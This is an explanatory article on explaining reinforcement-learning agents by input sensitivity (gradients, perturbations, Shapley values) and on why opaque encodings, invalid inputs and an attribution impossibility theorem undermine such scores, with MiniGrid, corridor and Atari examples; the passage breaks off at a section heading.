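# Explaining Reinforcement-Learning Agents by Input Sensitivity, and Why Opaque Encodings Defeat It

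## Agents, encodings and the measurement of input sensitivity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent receives information about its surroundings, takes an action, and gets a number, called the reward, that scores what happened. Training adjusts the agent so that its actions collect more reward. The trained agent is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns a list of numbers into a choice of action. Anyone with the network can inspect the arithmetic, but nobody wrote it, and reading it does not reveal why the agent chose a particular action.

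A common way to explain an agent's choice is sensitivity analysis, in which one changes the agent's inputs and scores each input by how much the output changes. If a small rise in tank pressure makes a controller shut off a compressor, pressure gets a high score. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no theory of how the network works. But it gives one score per input number, so its usefulness depends on whether people know what each number stands for, and for many agents nobody does.

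### The parts of a trained agent

The standard formal description, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, also use, runs in discrete steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent learns to maximise the expected return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

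$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. The policy π is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. Many agents also compute a value estimate, a forecast of the return from the current state or after a particular action. Some agents have no separate policy network and take the action with the highest estimate.

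MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, is a convenient example. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Go To Object* describes a task in which the agent has to reach a named object, such as a red ball. The agent can turn left, turn right, step forward or signal that it has finished. Success gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) and failure gives 0, so an agent that succeeds in half the allowed steps gets 0.55.

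By default, the MiniGrid agent receives only a 7 by 7 cell view of the room, a compass direction and a line of text that states the mission. Researchers call such partial information an "observation" and the full situation the "state". An agent that sees only part of the situation often needs memory. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists recurrent networks, which carry numbers forward from one step to the next, as a common choice for such settings. Memory complicates explanation because the agent's present move may depend on a key it passed ten steps ago, and no change to the present observation would reveal that.

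### One situation in four encodings

An encoding is the scheme that turns a situation into the numbers a network receives. One encoding is a picture of the agent's view. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* draws each cell as 8 by 8 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue brightness, so a view of 7 by 7 cells becomes 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 numbers. A single pixel has no name, but neighbouring pixels form shapes a person can see, such as a grey wall along one edge of the view.

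MiniGrid's default encoding is far more compact. It describes each cell with three integers, for the kind of object, its colour and its state, so the whole view takes 147 numbers. A grey wall is (2, 5, 0). Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* assigns 2 to a wall, 5 to a key, 6 to a ball, 8 to the goal and 9 to lava. The order is arbitrary. The goal and lava have adjacent numbers, although the goal earns a reward and lava ends the attempt with none. The meaning of the third integer also depends on what the cell holds. For a door, it indicates open, closed or locked. For a wall, it is always zero and carries no information. In the full-map version, it gives the direction the agent faces if the cell holds the agent.

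One-hot encoding replaces each integer with a row of zeros that has a single 1 at the matching position. Eleven kinds of object, six colours and three door states make 20 entries per cell, and the grey wall has ones at positions 2, 16 and 17, counting from zero. The view now takes 980 entries, mostly zeros, but each entry has a plain meaning, such as "this cell holds a key".

Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, let a network devise the encoding. They trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes a picture into a short description and then redraws the picture from it, on images of whole MiniGrid maps. Its first half turns the picture into 36 short vectors. The next step compares each vector $z_i$ with a learned list of 256 reference vectors $e_j$ and keeps only the number of the nearest one:

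$$c_i=\arg\min_j \lVert z_i-e_j\rVert$$

The agent receives these 36 code numbers in one-hot form, as 9,216 entries, 36 of which are ones. The training objective depends on how well the redrawn picture matches the original. It doesn't require code 117 to mean "key", and a key may well change several codes at once or share one with the wall beside it. Engineers still have a practical reason to use these codes, even though they can't read them, because agents adapted to new map layouts faster with them than with ordinary continuous vectors.

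An encoding is opaque when its individual entries do not each represent something a person can name. The learned code is a clear case. The integer encoding is closer to borderline because a person can name what an entry represents ("kind of object"), but the size of the number has no meaning, since nothing is halfway between a key and a ball. An input is valid if the environment and its encoding can produce it. The triple (2.5, 5, 0) is invalid, as is a one-hot row that puts both a key and lava in the same cell. Sensitivity analysis alters entries, so it can easily produce invalid inputs, and the same behaviour can receive quite different scores when only the encoding changes.

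### Gradients, perturbations and Shapley values

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input moves by a very small amount while everything else stays fixed. For input $j$ in state $s$ the score is

$$g_j(s)=\left|\frac{\partial \pi(s)}{\partial s_j}\right|$$

The output may be the probability of an action, a value estimate, or a continuous action such as a motor setting. One backward pass through the network gives the scores for all inputs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to image classifiers and drew the scores over the image as a saliency map. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied it to game-playing agents, with one map for the value estimate and another for the advantage of one action over the others. The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, so it suits quantities that vary smoothly. In MiniGrid,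 where integers represent objects, it measures the effect of moving from 5 towards 5.01, which represents no object.

A perturbation score comes from changing an input by a definite amount δ and running the network again:

$$w_i(s)=\frac{\left|\pi(s\text{ with }s_i+\delta)-\pi(s)\right|}{\delta}$$

This requires repeated runs for every observation, which *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites as a drawback. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that when actions are discrete, a perturbation may bring the agent closer to choosing another action without changing its choice. The score is then zero, as if the input had no influence. They therefore offer a second score, which divides the change in the value estimate by δ. But an input can change the value estimate without affecting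 the decision. In their example of an agent that irrigates crops, pests lower the expected harvest however much water the agent gives, so pests would still get a high score.

Wang and colleagues also object to changing one input alone. Humidity affects crop weight, so changing humidity while holding crop weight fixed may describe a field that could never occur. Their method uses a causal model to work out how the other inputs would change in response. It can also trace the effect of today's humidity on tomorrow's watering, which a score for a single time step cannot. But someone has to supply a diagram of which variables affect which, and while that is feasible for a field of crops, it is hard to imagine for 9,216 code entries.

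Gradients and single perturbations share a blind spot: two inputs can back each other up, so that changing either one alone does nothing. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over every set of other inputs that could be known:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs and $v(C)$ is the output when only the inputs in $C$ are known. If the inputs become known one at a time in random order, $\phi_i$ is the average change in the output when input $i$ becomes known.

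Beechey and colleagues give the example of a self-driving vehicle at a junction, where a sign shows a direction (right) and a distance (ten miles). Agent A follows the direction and ignores the distance. Agent B turns right if it sees either the word "right" or the figure ten. With no information, both agents choose at random, so the probability of turning right is 0.5. With full information, it is 1. For agent A, the direction adds 0.5 whenever it arrives, so its Shapley value is 0.5 and that of the distance is 0. For agent B, whichever input arrives first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. The Shapley values therefore differ even though both agents make the same turn. Changing one input at a time would have given agent B zero for both inputs.

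The weak point is $v(C)$, because a network needs a value for every input, even when an input such as the distance is treated as unknown. One option is to average the policy's output over states that match the known inputs, but this can give credit to an input the policy never uses because it correlates with one the policy does use. Another is to replace the unknown inputs with values drawn independently of the known ones. Unused inputs then correctly get zero, but the averages include combinations of inputs that cannot occur. Exact computation is also infeasible for all but short lists of inputs, because the number of subsets grows so quickly. The 147 integers of a MiniGrid view have about 10<sup>44</sup> subsets. Practitioners sample instead, often with SHAP, a family of approximations.

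### A controller with named inputs

All three measures do well on an industrial controller trained for the compressed-air supply of a tool factory, described in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The plant has three 30-kilowatt compressors, one fixed-speed and two variable-speed, and about five cubic metres of storage. The agent receives five to nine named numbers: the tank pressure, a forecast of demand for the next one, three or five intervals of five seconds, and the current level of each compressor. It returns settings for the compressors. The reward subtracts the cost of electricity, a penalty for pressure above a reference level and a penalty for switching machines too often. On a representative day of real factory demand, the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed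 controller.

Bezold and colleagues computed the gradient for each input at 800 randomly generated states and averaged the absolute values:

$$G_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_j(s_i)$$

Pressure ranked first in every configuration, including a simplified one with a single compressor. The nearest demand forecast ranked second, and the compressor levels scored low. A perturbation test was consistent with this ranking. The researchers held pressure at fixed values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and varied the forecast from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. At the lower pressures, the output rose with forecast demand, smoothly with one compressor and in steps with three. SHAP values mostly gave the same ranking as the gradients. They differed in the set-up with three compressors and a three-interval forecast, where SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the nearest forecast and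 the gradients ranked it below.

These explanations are useful largely because the inputs have known meanings. A pressure has a unit and an order, a slightly higher pressure is still a pressure, and an engineer knows beforehand roughly which inputs ought to matter. When Bezold and colleagues ran SHAP on an agent after only five rounds of training, a compressor level ranked highest. They treat this as a misidentification and conclude that such scores are informative only once the agent is competent. It seems at least as likely that the scores correctly described a bad policy. Either way, people could see that the result was odd because they have expectations about compressor levels, which they don't have about individual entries in a learned code.

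The network also contains a recurrent memory. The published scores cover pressure, forecast and compressor levels but not the memory's contents, so they do not measure how much past readings affect the settings.

### Three questions behind one "why"

Bezold and colleagues infer more than their scores show. The policy cuts output when pressure is high, and they infer that it has learned to account for the extra energy that compression at high pressure uses. But the reward also penalises high pressure directly, and a policy shaped only by that penalty could show the same sensitivity. The scores measure which inputs affect an action, while the inference is about what the agent is pursuing. What the network represents is a separate question from both.

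Sensitivity scores directly measure only which inputs affect a particular action, and they depend on which output the analyst chose. In the road-sign example, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign affects which way the vehicle turns but not how far it travels. The distance on the sign also helps an onlooker predict the length of the trip, even if the vehicle ignores that distance.

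Asking what the network represents means asking which facts about the situation its activations carry and whether later steps use them. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that attribution methods can identify influential parts of an input without revealing how a model represents them or uses them across its layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that saliency maps are useful clues, but that an explanation of the mechanism has to name internal variables and causal pathways that interventions can test.

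An agent's goal concerns the outcome its policy brings about across many situations, including unfamiliar ones. When Meyer and colleagues reshuffled their maps during training, the inner walls and objects moved but the green goal square stayed in place. A policy that heads for the green square and a policy that heads for that location could therefore earn the same reward on every such map. High sensitivity scores on the green pixels would be evidence that the square affects the agent's next move, but they would not show where the agent would go if the square were moved.

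Moving the square and watching what happens is a game-state intervention. The researcher changes the game state and the environment produces the new input, so the input is valid under any encoding. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) cites an example in which Atrey, Clary and Jensen mirrored the wall of bricks in the Atari game Breakout.

To find out what a network represents, researchers usually start with a probe, a small model trained to read a specific quantity, such as the distance to a door, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use an activation intervention, in which they replace or disturb activations and measure the change in behaviour. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) reviews several techniques of this kind.

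A probe can detect only the concepts a researcher chooses to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large set, in the hope that each feature can be named. Barez and colleagues caution that many of these features may be illusory or play no causal role, so a plausible name still needs to be supported by an intervention on the feature.

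Other researchers leave the network unchanged and train a surrogate policy, a readable model such as a decision tree or a short program, to imitate the agent. Decision trees are the most common form in Saulières's survey, with 17 works. Researchers usually measure success by fidelity, which is how often the surrogate chooses the same action as the agent. A surrogate with high fidelity can still compute its actions differently from the agent, and people can't understand a decision tree if its branches test inputs they can't read.

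## One policy under four encodings: a worked example and the theorems behind it

The effect of an encoding is easy to check in an agent small enough to work out by hand. Consider an agent that moves along a corridor of four squares, numbered 0 to 3 from left to right, and is equally likely to be in any of them. Its policy is to move right in squares 0 and 1 and left in squares 2 and 3.

Suppose the agent is in square 0 and someone asks why it moves right. The natural answer is that it is in the left half of the corridor. To see whether sensitivity analysis leads there, take as the output the probability of moving right, which is 1 in squares 0 and 1 and 0 in the other two. Its average over the corridor is 1/2, so under any encoding the Shapley values in square 0 have to add up to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Only the division among the entries can differ. Four encodings give these scores:

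| Encoding | Input in square 0 | Action after changing one entry | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 0 | left for the high bit, right for the low bit | 1/2, 0 |
| Scrambled | 0 0 | left for either entry | 1/4, 1/4 |
| One-hot | 1 0 0 0 | no single change gives a valid input | vary with the treatment of unknown entries |
| High bit stored three times, then the low bit | 0 0 0 0 | right for every entry | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 0 |

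### Plain bits and scrambled bits

The binary code writes each square's number in two bits, so squares 0 to 3 become 00, 01, 10 and 11. The high bit is 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half, and the low bit separates the two squares within each half. Learning that the high bit is 0 raises the probability of moving right from 1/2 to 1, whether or not the low bit is already known. Learning the low bit never changes this probability. All the scores therefore identify the high bit as the important one, and anyone who knows what the high bit means gets the natural answer.

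The first entry of the scrambled code is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The second entry is the low bit. Squares 0 to 3 become 00, 11, 10 and 01. Each square still has its own pair of entries, so no information is lost, and a network can follow the same policy by moving right whenever the two entries are equal.

In square 0, learning that the first entry is 0 leaves two possibilities, squares 0 and 3. The agent moves right in one and left in the other, so the average stays at 1/2. Learning only that the second entry is 0 leaves squares 0 and 2, with the same result. Each entry alone has an average effect of zero. With both entries the output is 1, so whichever entry arrives second gets the full 1/2:

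$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$$

Flipping either entry instead reverses the agent's action in every square of the corridor. For example, flipping the first entry of 00 gives 10, which is square 2, and flipping the second gives 01, which is square 3. The agent moves left in both squares.

So one analyst could correctly calculate that each entry has no effect on average, another that each has the largest possible effect, and a third could correctly assign each a score of 1/4. But nobody can tell from these scores that the agent is in the left half, because that fact now depends on how the entries relate to each other. This failure can be called spread-out meaning, where several entries together encode a fact that a person could name, but no single entry encodes it.

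The effect grows with the number of entries. Take a corridor of 2<sup>n</sup> squares in which the agent moves right throughout the left half. Write the square's number in n bits, and then replace the high bit with the XOR of all n. To recover the high bit, a network has to combine every entry, because the high bit now equals their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. As long as one entry is unknown, the parity is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average output stays at 1/2. Only the last entry to arrive makes a difference. In the Shapley formula just one set of other inputs contributes, the set of all of them:

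$$\phi_i=\frac{(n-1)!\,0!}{n!}\left(1-\frac12\right)=\frac{1}{2n}$$

Each Shapley value is 0.05 with ten entries and about 0.0005 with 1,024, yet flipping any one entry still reverses the action every time. With 1,024 entries, the values have to be estimated by sampling random orders of the entries. An entry contributes 1/2 when it comes last and nothing otherwise, so in a few hundred random orders a given entry would most likely score exactly zero.

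### Inputs that cannot occur, and copies that hide each other

In the one-hot code, squares 0 to 3 become 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. Every valid input contains exactly one 1, so changing a single entry leaves either no 1 or two of them. A network still returns an output for such an input, but the policy on the four squares does not determine that output. For example, suppose network P computes the probability of moving right as $x_0+x_1$, and network Q computes it as $1-x_2-x_3$. They agree in every square. In square 0, switching off $x_0$ takes P's output from 1 to 0 and leaves Q's at 1, while switching on $x_2$ leaves P's at 1 and takes Q's to 0. An analyst would describe two different policies, although the agent behaves identically under both networks. These perturbations are invalid, so the scores depend on outputs for situations that never arise.

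Shapley values do not settle the matter, because they depend on how the analyst fills in unknown inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation (2026)* describes this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and the corridor illustrates both. If the analyst fills unknown entries with independent draws, in which each entry is 1 a quarter of the time, P's scores in square 0 are 3/4, −1/4, 0 and 0, while Q's are 0, 0, 1/4 and 1/4. These scores reflect each network's arithmetic but depend partly on impossible inputs. If the analyst instead averages over the squares that match the known entries, both networks get 23/72, −5/72, 9/72 and 9/72. These scores use only valid inputs, so they depend only on behaviour and cannot show which entries a network uses.

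Standard tools produce impossible inputs by default. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on random variations of one input. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME varies one-hot columns independently, so on data about people it creates people with two occupations or none. When Patel told the software which columns were categories, it drew a whole occupation at a time, but still without regard to the person's other features.

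The last encoding stores the high bit three times and the low bit once, and the network acts on the majority of the three copies. Square 0 becomes 0000. Flipping one copy leaves the majority unchanged, and the network doesn't use the low bit, so no single change alters the action in any square. An analyst who relied on single changes would conclude that the agent ignores its input. This is hidden redundancy, the same problem as with the vehicle that turns right on seeing either the word "right" or the figure ten. Shapley values work better here, giving each copy 1/6 and the low bit 0, but they divide the credit among the copies. With fifty copies, each would get 1/100, and a list of the most important inputs might rank a trivial one above all of them.

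The agent's behaviour on the four squares is the same throughout. The differences come from the encoding and, in the one-hot case, also from how the network responds to inputs it will never receive.

### The memory of an Atari console

The scrambled code is artificial, but computers routinely pack numbers into bits, which causes milder versions of the same problem. One example is the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, because researchers have trained agents directly on its memory. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets an agent play the console's games through an emulator. The agent can receive either the screen or the contents of the console's memory, which is only 128 bytes, or 1,024 bits. Those bits hold the complete state of the game, including the positions of objects, timers and health indicators.

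Game programmers often used the bits as parts of 4-bit or 8-bit words, so a single bit seldom has a meaning of its own. Suppose one 8-bit word holds the column of a ball. Column 127 is 01111111 and column 128 is 10000000, so moving the ball one column changes all eight bits. Flipping only the top bit moves the ball 128 columns. From column 100 it would land on column 228, but the screen is only 160 columns wide. A sensitivity score for the top bit therefore measures the agent's response to a jump that the game would never produce, and the eight scores together don't amount to a score for the ball's position.

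Bellemare and colleagues had to deal with this when they built an agent for the memory. Their agent was linear: it estimated the value of each action by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the results. A linear function can rebuild a word from its bits, because the word's value is already a weighted sum of them. It cannot relate two words to each other, for example to compare the column of the ball with that of a paddle by multiplying them. So the researchers added the logical AND of every pair of bits, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. If one word has bits $b_j$ and another has bits $c_k$, their product is a weighted sum of those pairs:

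$$xy=\sum_j\sum_k 2^{\,j+k}\,b_j c_k$$

This increased the number of inputs from 1,024 to 524,800. Adding pairwise ANDs would also let a linear agent represent the policy in the scrambled corridor, where the probability of moving right is $1-a-b+2ab$ for entries $a$ and $b$. No weights on $a$ and $b$ alone give that function, but adding a weight on their AND does. A parity of three entries would require a product of three bits, so pairwise ANDs would not be enough.

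A linear agent is about as easy to inspect as a trained policy can be, since each input has a single weight, which is also the gradient. Even so, it is hard to see what anyone could learn from half a million weights on pairs of unnamed bits. The encoding also seems to have made learning harder. Bellemare and colleagues compared their methods across 55 games and were surprised that the memory agent did not do better than agents using the screen. The best screen method, which recorded the colours in a coarse grid along with pairs of them, scored significantly higher than the memory agent in 29 games and lower in 20. They concluded that the screen carries structure that is not easy to extract from the bits.

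Neural networks later extracted more of it. Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016), in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, gave networks the 128 bytes as numbers between 0 and 1. They compared a network with four hidden layers to a similar agent that saw the screen, using each agent's best test period. The memory network scored 178 in Breakout and 2,680 in the submarine game Seaquest, while the screen agent scored 213 and 1,808. They then plotted the weights that connect each memory cell to the first layer. The plot suggested that cells 95 to 105 mattered most in Breakout and cells 90 to 105 in Seaquest, but they did not identify what those cells hold. They also wrote that their agents were "unaware" of quantities such as Seaquest's oxygen counter. The plot can't confirm this because it doesn't show which cell is the oxygen counter.

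Someone has to look that up in a source outside both the agent and the data. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, did so for 22 games by reading source code or commented disassemblies, which are annotated listings that enthusiasts reconstructed from the game cartridges. They found and verified 308 variables, such as the position of the player's character, the number of lives left and the room number in Montezuma's Revenge. They labelled six variables in Pong and 35 in Breakout, where most record the state of the wall of bricks. Their software reports these labels for every frame, so a researcher can name some of the cells.

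Even reading a listing requires knowledge of the machine. In a forum thread called *ram bits info for atari 2600 games*, SpiceWare (2019), who programs for the console, explains that it has no registers for the horizontal and vertical positions of moving objects. A program sets a coarse horizontal position by triggering a signal at the right moment as the television beam crosses the screen, then applies a fine adjustment. It must also keep track of the vertical position itself. A programmer may well store positions in whatever form suits that procedure, or keep the same quantity in two places. Changing only one of the two copies might have no effect, so an outside observer could not distinguish it from a cell that the agent ignores.

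### An impossibility theorem

Names for the inputs remove some of these difficulties, but not all of them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of scores can fail even when every input is a familiar quantity such as income or temperature. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over a baseline distribution μ of reference inputs:

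$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP is both complete and linear, at least in its usual form, which draws unknown inputs independently of the known ones. Integrated gradients also has both properties. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies the average for each input by that input's change from the baseline. Plain gradients are not complete.

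The question for the user is how the model behaves when input $j$ moves a distance of at most δ from its present value. Does the output rise or fall, for instance, or does it stay flat? Suppose that the user has to decide between two such behaviours and can see only the scores. Let $p_0$ be the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable model with the first behaviour, and $p_1$ the same for the second. The theorem states that

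$$p_0+p_1\le 1$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. No rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee anything better.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the input varies continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the small neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, because ReLU networks, a common type, compute exactly such piecewise linear functions.

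The proof relies on the fact that a complete score depends on the model's behaviour far from the input, while the local question concerns only its behaviour nearby. Consider a model with one input, set to 0, with a baseline uniform between −1 and 1 and a neighbourhood from −0.2 to 0.2. Completeness requires the score to be $f(0)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. The functions $f(x)=x$, $f(x)=-x$ and $f(x)=0$ all score 0, so a score of 0 doesn't show whether the function is rising, falling or flat near the input.

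The score can also be nonzero where the function is locally flat. A function that is zero up to 0.2 and then falls with a slope of −6.25 has an average of −1 over the baseline, so its score at the input 0 is 1, although no change within the neighbourhood affects the output. In general, whatever the function does near the input, one can choose its slope outside the neighbourhood to produce any desired score. Bilodeau and colleagues use this freedom to build two models with opposite local behaviour and the same score. A user who answers "rising" with probability $q$ on seeing that score is right with probability $q$ about one model and $1-q$ about the other, and these add up to 1. Linearity extends the construction to many inputs, because one can add functions of one input each and treat them separately.

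People do read scores in the way the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial analysis that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

The corridor's scores go wrong, or become hard to use, because of what the entries stand for, while the theorem concerns scores that go wrong because one number has to summarise both nearby and distant behaviour. An agent with an opaque encoding can have both problems. The theorem does not apply to the scrambled code, however, because binary entries have no small neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few values, but they do not write it out.

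Some tools remain. For a sufficiently small change in one input, the gradient does tell a user whether the output responds, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can be no better than guessing at that same task. All the methods work if the model is linear. And a user can always skip the scores and run the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output changes at a rate of at most $L$ per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of ε somewhere within a distance δ. With $n$ random trials on a single input there are no false alarms, and the probability of catching a real effect is at least

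$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L=1$, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give about 92%. The number of trials needed rises steeply when inputs have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, would take roughly 20,000 runs to pass 90%. By the same arithmetic, twenty inputs would take about 200 million. For a network with thousands of entries, repeated queries are practical only if the researcher can tell which changes are worth trying. One obvious option is to change the situation itself, which in the one-hot corridor means testing four squares instead of sixteen combinations of entries.

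### Trained networks and average cases

A theorem about the least favourable model may have little bearing on the networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their theory does not rule out that training data and learning algorithms add structure that makes the scores informative. They respond in two ways.

The first is an average over a simple family of models, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $n$ is a whole number of at least 2 and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$, under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. If the baseline averages zero, for example, the output rises with $x$ but the score is negative for any $a$ between 1/2 and 2, and about 29% of draws fall in that range. So the failure does not require a carefully constructed model, although these one-input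 curves are much simpler than a trained network.

The second response is an experiment on eight standard datasets. Five were tables on subjects such as wine, credit approval and chess outcomes, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks, took 20 test examples, and measured a feature's true effect by moving it up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recording the output. They then checked how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of the gradient did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

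That answers much of the objection, since these were ordinary trained networks. The image results deserve less weight because Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature, while the SHAP software they used on images blocks out groups of pixels. A score that is a poor guide to one pixel may still be a reasonable guide to its group. The experiment also left out categorical features, so it doesn't test the one-hot case, and it covered only classifiers and predictors of a number, not agents.

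### Re-encoding a feature for a fixed classifier

The corridor's four networks behave alike, but each has its own input format. A stricter comparison would keep one trained model and change only the format of its data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) did this with binary classifiers, which involve no actions or rewards. One used eight features, such as age and education, to predict whether someone in Virginia earned more than $50,000 a year. For one individual, SHAP gave age a weight of 0.99 and ranked it first. The researchers then divided ages into 12 equal-width intervals and replaced each person's age with the median age of the interval. The classifier and its prediction stayed the same, but the weight of age fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth.

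Hwang and colleagues present this as a way to cheat. A lender who fears an audit could choose intervals that make age look unimportant and hand over the data in that form. When the researchers searched for such intervals automatically, the scores still added up to the classifier's original decision for at least 88% of people. The effects were larger in a separate set of experiments, where the rank of age sometimes changed by as much as 20 positions. However, the researchers trained a new classifier for each encoding in those experiments, so part of the change may reflect a different model.

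Even when the classifier stays fixed, grouping ages changes the number it receives. Grouping also discards information, which none of the corridor's codes does. Patel proved that for KernelSHAP, the variant that estimates Shapley values by sampling, the comparison is equivalent to explaining the unchanged model for a person with a rounded age, against a background of people with rounded ages. The explanation therefore changes partly because the input and the background have changed.

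Patel also compared the size of the effect with the method's own randomness. The test used a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on US census data, and explained its predictions for 120 people. Grouping age changed its SHAP score 2.4 to 59 times as much as running SHAP again did. The largest ratio corresponds to a median change of about 0.02 in a predicted probability, and at most 5.8% of predictions switched class. The overall ranking of features barely moved and the top three typically stayed the same, although under the coarsest grouping the rank of age shifted by at least one place for 80% of people. A fall from first to fifth is possible, but Patel's results suggest that it is not typical.

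Hwang and colleagues add up the SHAP scores of all the one-hot entries that come from one feature. They do this because a medical model may have one entry for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker", and SHAP might credit either or both for the same fact. The method also works in the corridor, where the four scores add up to 1/2 for both network P and network Q, correctly crediting the agent's position as a whole. But the analyst has to know which entries belong together, which people know for occupations and numbered objects but generally not for learned codes.

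### SHAP scores and the performance of agents

In one earlier test of reinforcement-learning agents, *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues trained agents on six simulated control tasks: landing a spacecraft and moving five kinds of robot. The agents received between 8 and 27 inputs, all continuous quantities with plain names, such as the angle of a joint or the speed of the torso. Like the compressed-air controller, these agents are close to the best case for sensitivity analysis.

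The researchers scored each input by averaging the size of its SHAP values over 1,000 moments of play and over all the agent's motors. Then they hid one input at a time by fixing it at its average value, and ran the agent for 100 episodes. If the scores identify the inputs the agent needs, hiding a high-scoring input should lower the return more than hiding a low-scoring one, so the correlation between score and remaining return should be strongly negative.

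| Task | Correlation between an input's SHAP score and the return without it |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.909 |
| Lunar lander | −0.829 |
| Walker | −0.687 |
| Ant | −0.557 |
| Half-cheetah | −0.530 |
| Hopper | −0.036 |

The scores were at least somewhat informative in five of the six tasks. The exception was the hopper, a one-legged robot, because hiding any input ruined its performance. Most new hoppers trained from the start without the hidden input did fairly well, with returns of around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the full agent. The trained policy therefore depended on inputs that the task rarely required.

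SHAP scores measure how much each input affects the action, and a small change in action can have very different consequences. Recordings of the worst mismatches usually showed that after the researchers hid a low-scoring input, the robot fell over or the episode ended early because the robot left its permitted range. When they hid the angle of the swimmer's front tip, it did very well in some episodes and came to a standstill in others. The tip's speed of rotation is zero at both ends of its swing, so without the angle the agent had to guess which end it was at.

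Fixing an input at its average may also create invalid observations. A real joint's angle cannot stay fixed while its speed changes, so some of the collapses may reflect the agent's reaction to impossible readings. The choice of background data raises a related problem. Engelhardt and colleagues found that as few as five background points gave reasonable SHAP values, and that averages of clusters of similar observations worked better than randomly chosen observations. Such averages suit joint angles, but Patel avoided them for the census data because the average of two occupation codes can be a fraction that matches no occupation.

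Engelhardt and colleagues also hid several inputs together, choosing ones that had done little harm when hidden alone, and the agent often failed completely. They suggest that SHAP's difficulty with interactions between inputs may explain some of the surprising breakdowns. Hidden redundancy would also cause such breakdowns.

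## Atari agents that see the screen

Sensitivity analysis should have a better chance of explaining Atari agents that see the screen than agents that read the console's memory, because people can interpret the screen much more easily. Researchers usually alter whole patches of pixels, since a patch often shows something a person can name, such as a ball or a paddle. They have also used sensitivity analysis most often on agents of this kind. Saulières counts 32 works that produce saliency maps for agents, and most of the experiments in those works use Atari games.

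### Blurring one patch at a time

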